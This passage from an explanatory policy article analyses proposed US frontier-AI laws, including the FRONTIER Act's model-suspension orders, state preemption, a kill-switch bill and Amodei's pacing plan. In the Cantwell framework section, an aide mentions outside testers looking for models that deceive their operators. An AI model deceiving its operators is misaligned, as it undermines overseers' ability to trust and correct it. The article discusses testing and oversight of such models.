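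4. A final order lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it repeatedly, but must make new findings each time.

A developer could challenge a final order as arbitrary or unlawful in the federal district court in Washington. No court could review a provisional order before the final order, except on a claim that this part of the law or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. A developer that accused the Secretary of punishing it for its political views might not qualify for that exception, because it would be challenging the Secretary's motive for one order.

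The order that took Anthropic's models offline in June lasted 18 days. If Secretary Lutnick had used this procedure, he could have imposed and withdrawn the order before any judge looked at his reasons. Anthropic would have gained the right to demand a hearing and see the information he relied on, and Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days. The public might still have learned little, because the bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones.

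The most important limit on the President is a clause making this procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export law for that purpose, and a developer could ask a court to block an order that bypassed the procedure.

This protection depends on why the officials acted. If they said they were enforcing an ordinary export restriction rather than preventing a catastrophe, they could argue that the clause didn't apply. The developer would then have to persuade a judge that the stated reason was a pretext. Congress could close much of this gap by basing the clause on what an order does to a model, whatever reason officials give. Because Lutnick's June order relied on a statute, Congress can narrow that authority, even if the President might object that such a clause interferes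 with his control of national security.

The suspension power also brings the bill closer to compute oversight than its threshold alone would, because the Secretary could stop a model's development, including a training run in progress. But the government might not know about the run in time, because developers would not have to declare their chips or the location of their data centres, although they would have to register and report regularly on the risks of models they use internally.

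#### What the states would lose

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers related to catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. It could override Illinois's audit law, which an elected attorney general enforces. Illinois could argue that its duties aren't "new" because they predate the federal law, but a court might well read "new" to cover any duty beyond the federal ones.

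In exchange, state attorneys general, whom the President does not control, could receive developers' reports and enforce parts of the federal law, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for most violations. But once the federal government sued a developer, no state could bring a new case over the same violations, and any state case already under way would pause. A federal Attorney General friendly to the developer could therefore sue first and settle for a small penalty.

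In a release carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far and welcomed its narrower limits on state law. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected that those limits never expire. The group also criticised the bill for letting developers decide whether a risky model's benefits justify its release. The government can intervene after a release, but can do so beforehand only if it learns of an imminent danger.

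### Other bills and outlines

The AI Kill Switch Act would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The department could order them to do so after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office. The FRONTIER Act reserves much the same power for Commerce, so if Congress passed both bills, it would have to specify which Secretary prevailed.

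In September, Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford proposed that the Federal Trade Commission enforce new disclosure duties for certain AI companies (Gold 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Since *Slaughter*, the commissioners who would enforce those duties are no longer protected from removal.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a six-point framework on October 7. Under it, NIST would set standards for frontier models, the government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers complied. A committee aide said government experts might test whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons, while outside testers might look for models that deceive their operators. The framework has no legislative text, and the aide said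 enforcement was still to be negotiated, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). It therefore leaves open who could act on the auditors' results.

Three House members, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline of their SAFE AI Act on November 19. The announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), presents it as a plan for legislation. Whether the act makes anyone independent will depend on who can revoke an appointment, who can overrule a finding, and similar details that sponsors usually settle only in the bill itself. Mark Warner had already used the name SAFE AI Act in July for a bill on AI-generated sexual abuse images, according to his office (2026).

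Campaigners for stricter rules have also focused on the companies. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations asked for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies", for mandatory independent audits, and for states to keep the power to go further. They didn't ask for a regulator protected from the President. That is understandable after *Slaughter*, but binding standards give the President more control over the companies unless Congress limits how officials can use them.

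ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should do the first independent checks itself, because a private market for them doesn't yet exist. Private organisations could take over gradually, with government approval. This would avoid relying on inexperienced auditors chosen by developers, but in the early years the President's officials would do the testing as well as make the decisions.

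### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in AI development, with support from Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. The industry's warnings were running into "political intransigence" in Washington, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). In November Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under it, developers would have to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

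A power to block training would affect compute more directly than a pre-release review, because it could stop a company from using its chips for a particular run. The official with that power would answer to the President, so after the June order Anthropic has good reason to care about the procedure.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He has a point about incentives. Anthropic can pay for evaluators and withstand delays that a small competitor might not survive, and its employees know enough about testing to influence the government's standards. But the waiting period would burden the leading developers most, because they have the much stronger models that would be delayed. Congress could further reduce the burden on small companies with high revenue thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act.

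The charge of capture would be stronger if companies chose their own regulators or evaluators. Warner's first bill is open to that criticism because experts who work for developers could sit on the board, though they would have to stay out of votes that directly benefited their employers. The White House's September accord is more open to it because each company hires its own auditor, so opposing legislation doesn't prevent capture. A better test of any plan, including Amodei's, is whether someone other than the developer chooses the evaluators and can publish their findings.

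### The new Congress in January 2027

Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The FRONTIER Act is well placed to return because it has leaders from both parties. In the Senate, Cruz said in September that he was still working on a bill about catastrophic risk with Majority Leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Cantwell was not part of those talks.

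A change of party control would affect who writes the first draft and which bills get a hearing. Roll Call noted in October that Cantwell could chair the Commerce Committee again if Democrats control the Senate. She would probably start from mandatory federal standards and testing, whereas Cruz has emphasised judges and limits on state laws. Some Republicans might support her on testing. Senator Josh Hawley wrote on September 29 that frontier models should go through mandatory tests before release, for national security reasons.

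New leaders in Congress could not restore removal protection by passing a law, because *Slaughter* rests on the Constitution, but they could make an AI bill harder for a President to misuse. The FRONTIER Act's text, for example, would need only small changes to allow court review of a provisional order after a week, require the Secretary to answer a verifier's warning in writing, or let state cases continue alongside federal ones. Any such bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate, and the President could veto it.

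Congressional committees can do some things without the president's signature. A new chair could call the Commerce Secretary to explain an order, or ask the Government Accountability Office to study how the department chooses which models to restrict. A new chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee would also have the power that Brian Mast used in November to publish chip licence records.

Both parties also have a reason to limit the Secretary's discretion, whatever they think of Trump. His term ends in January 2029, so a law passed in 2027 would be in force mostly under later Presidents, and neither party can yet predict who they will be.
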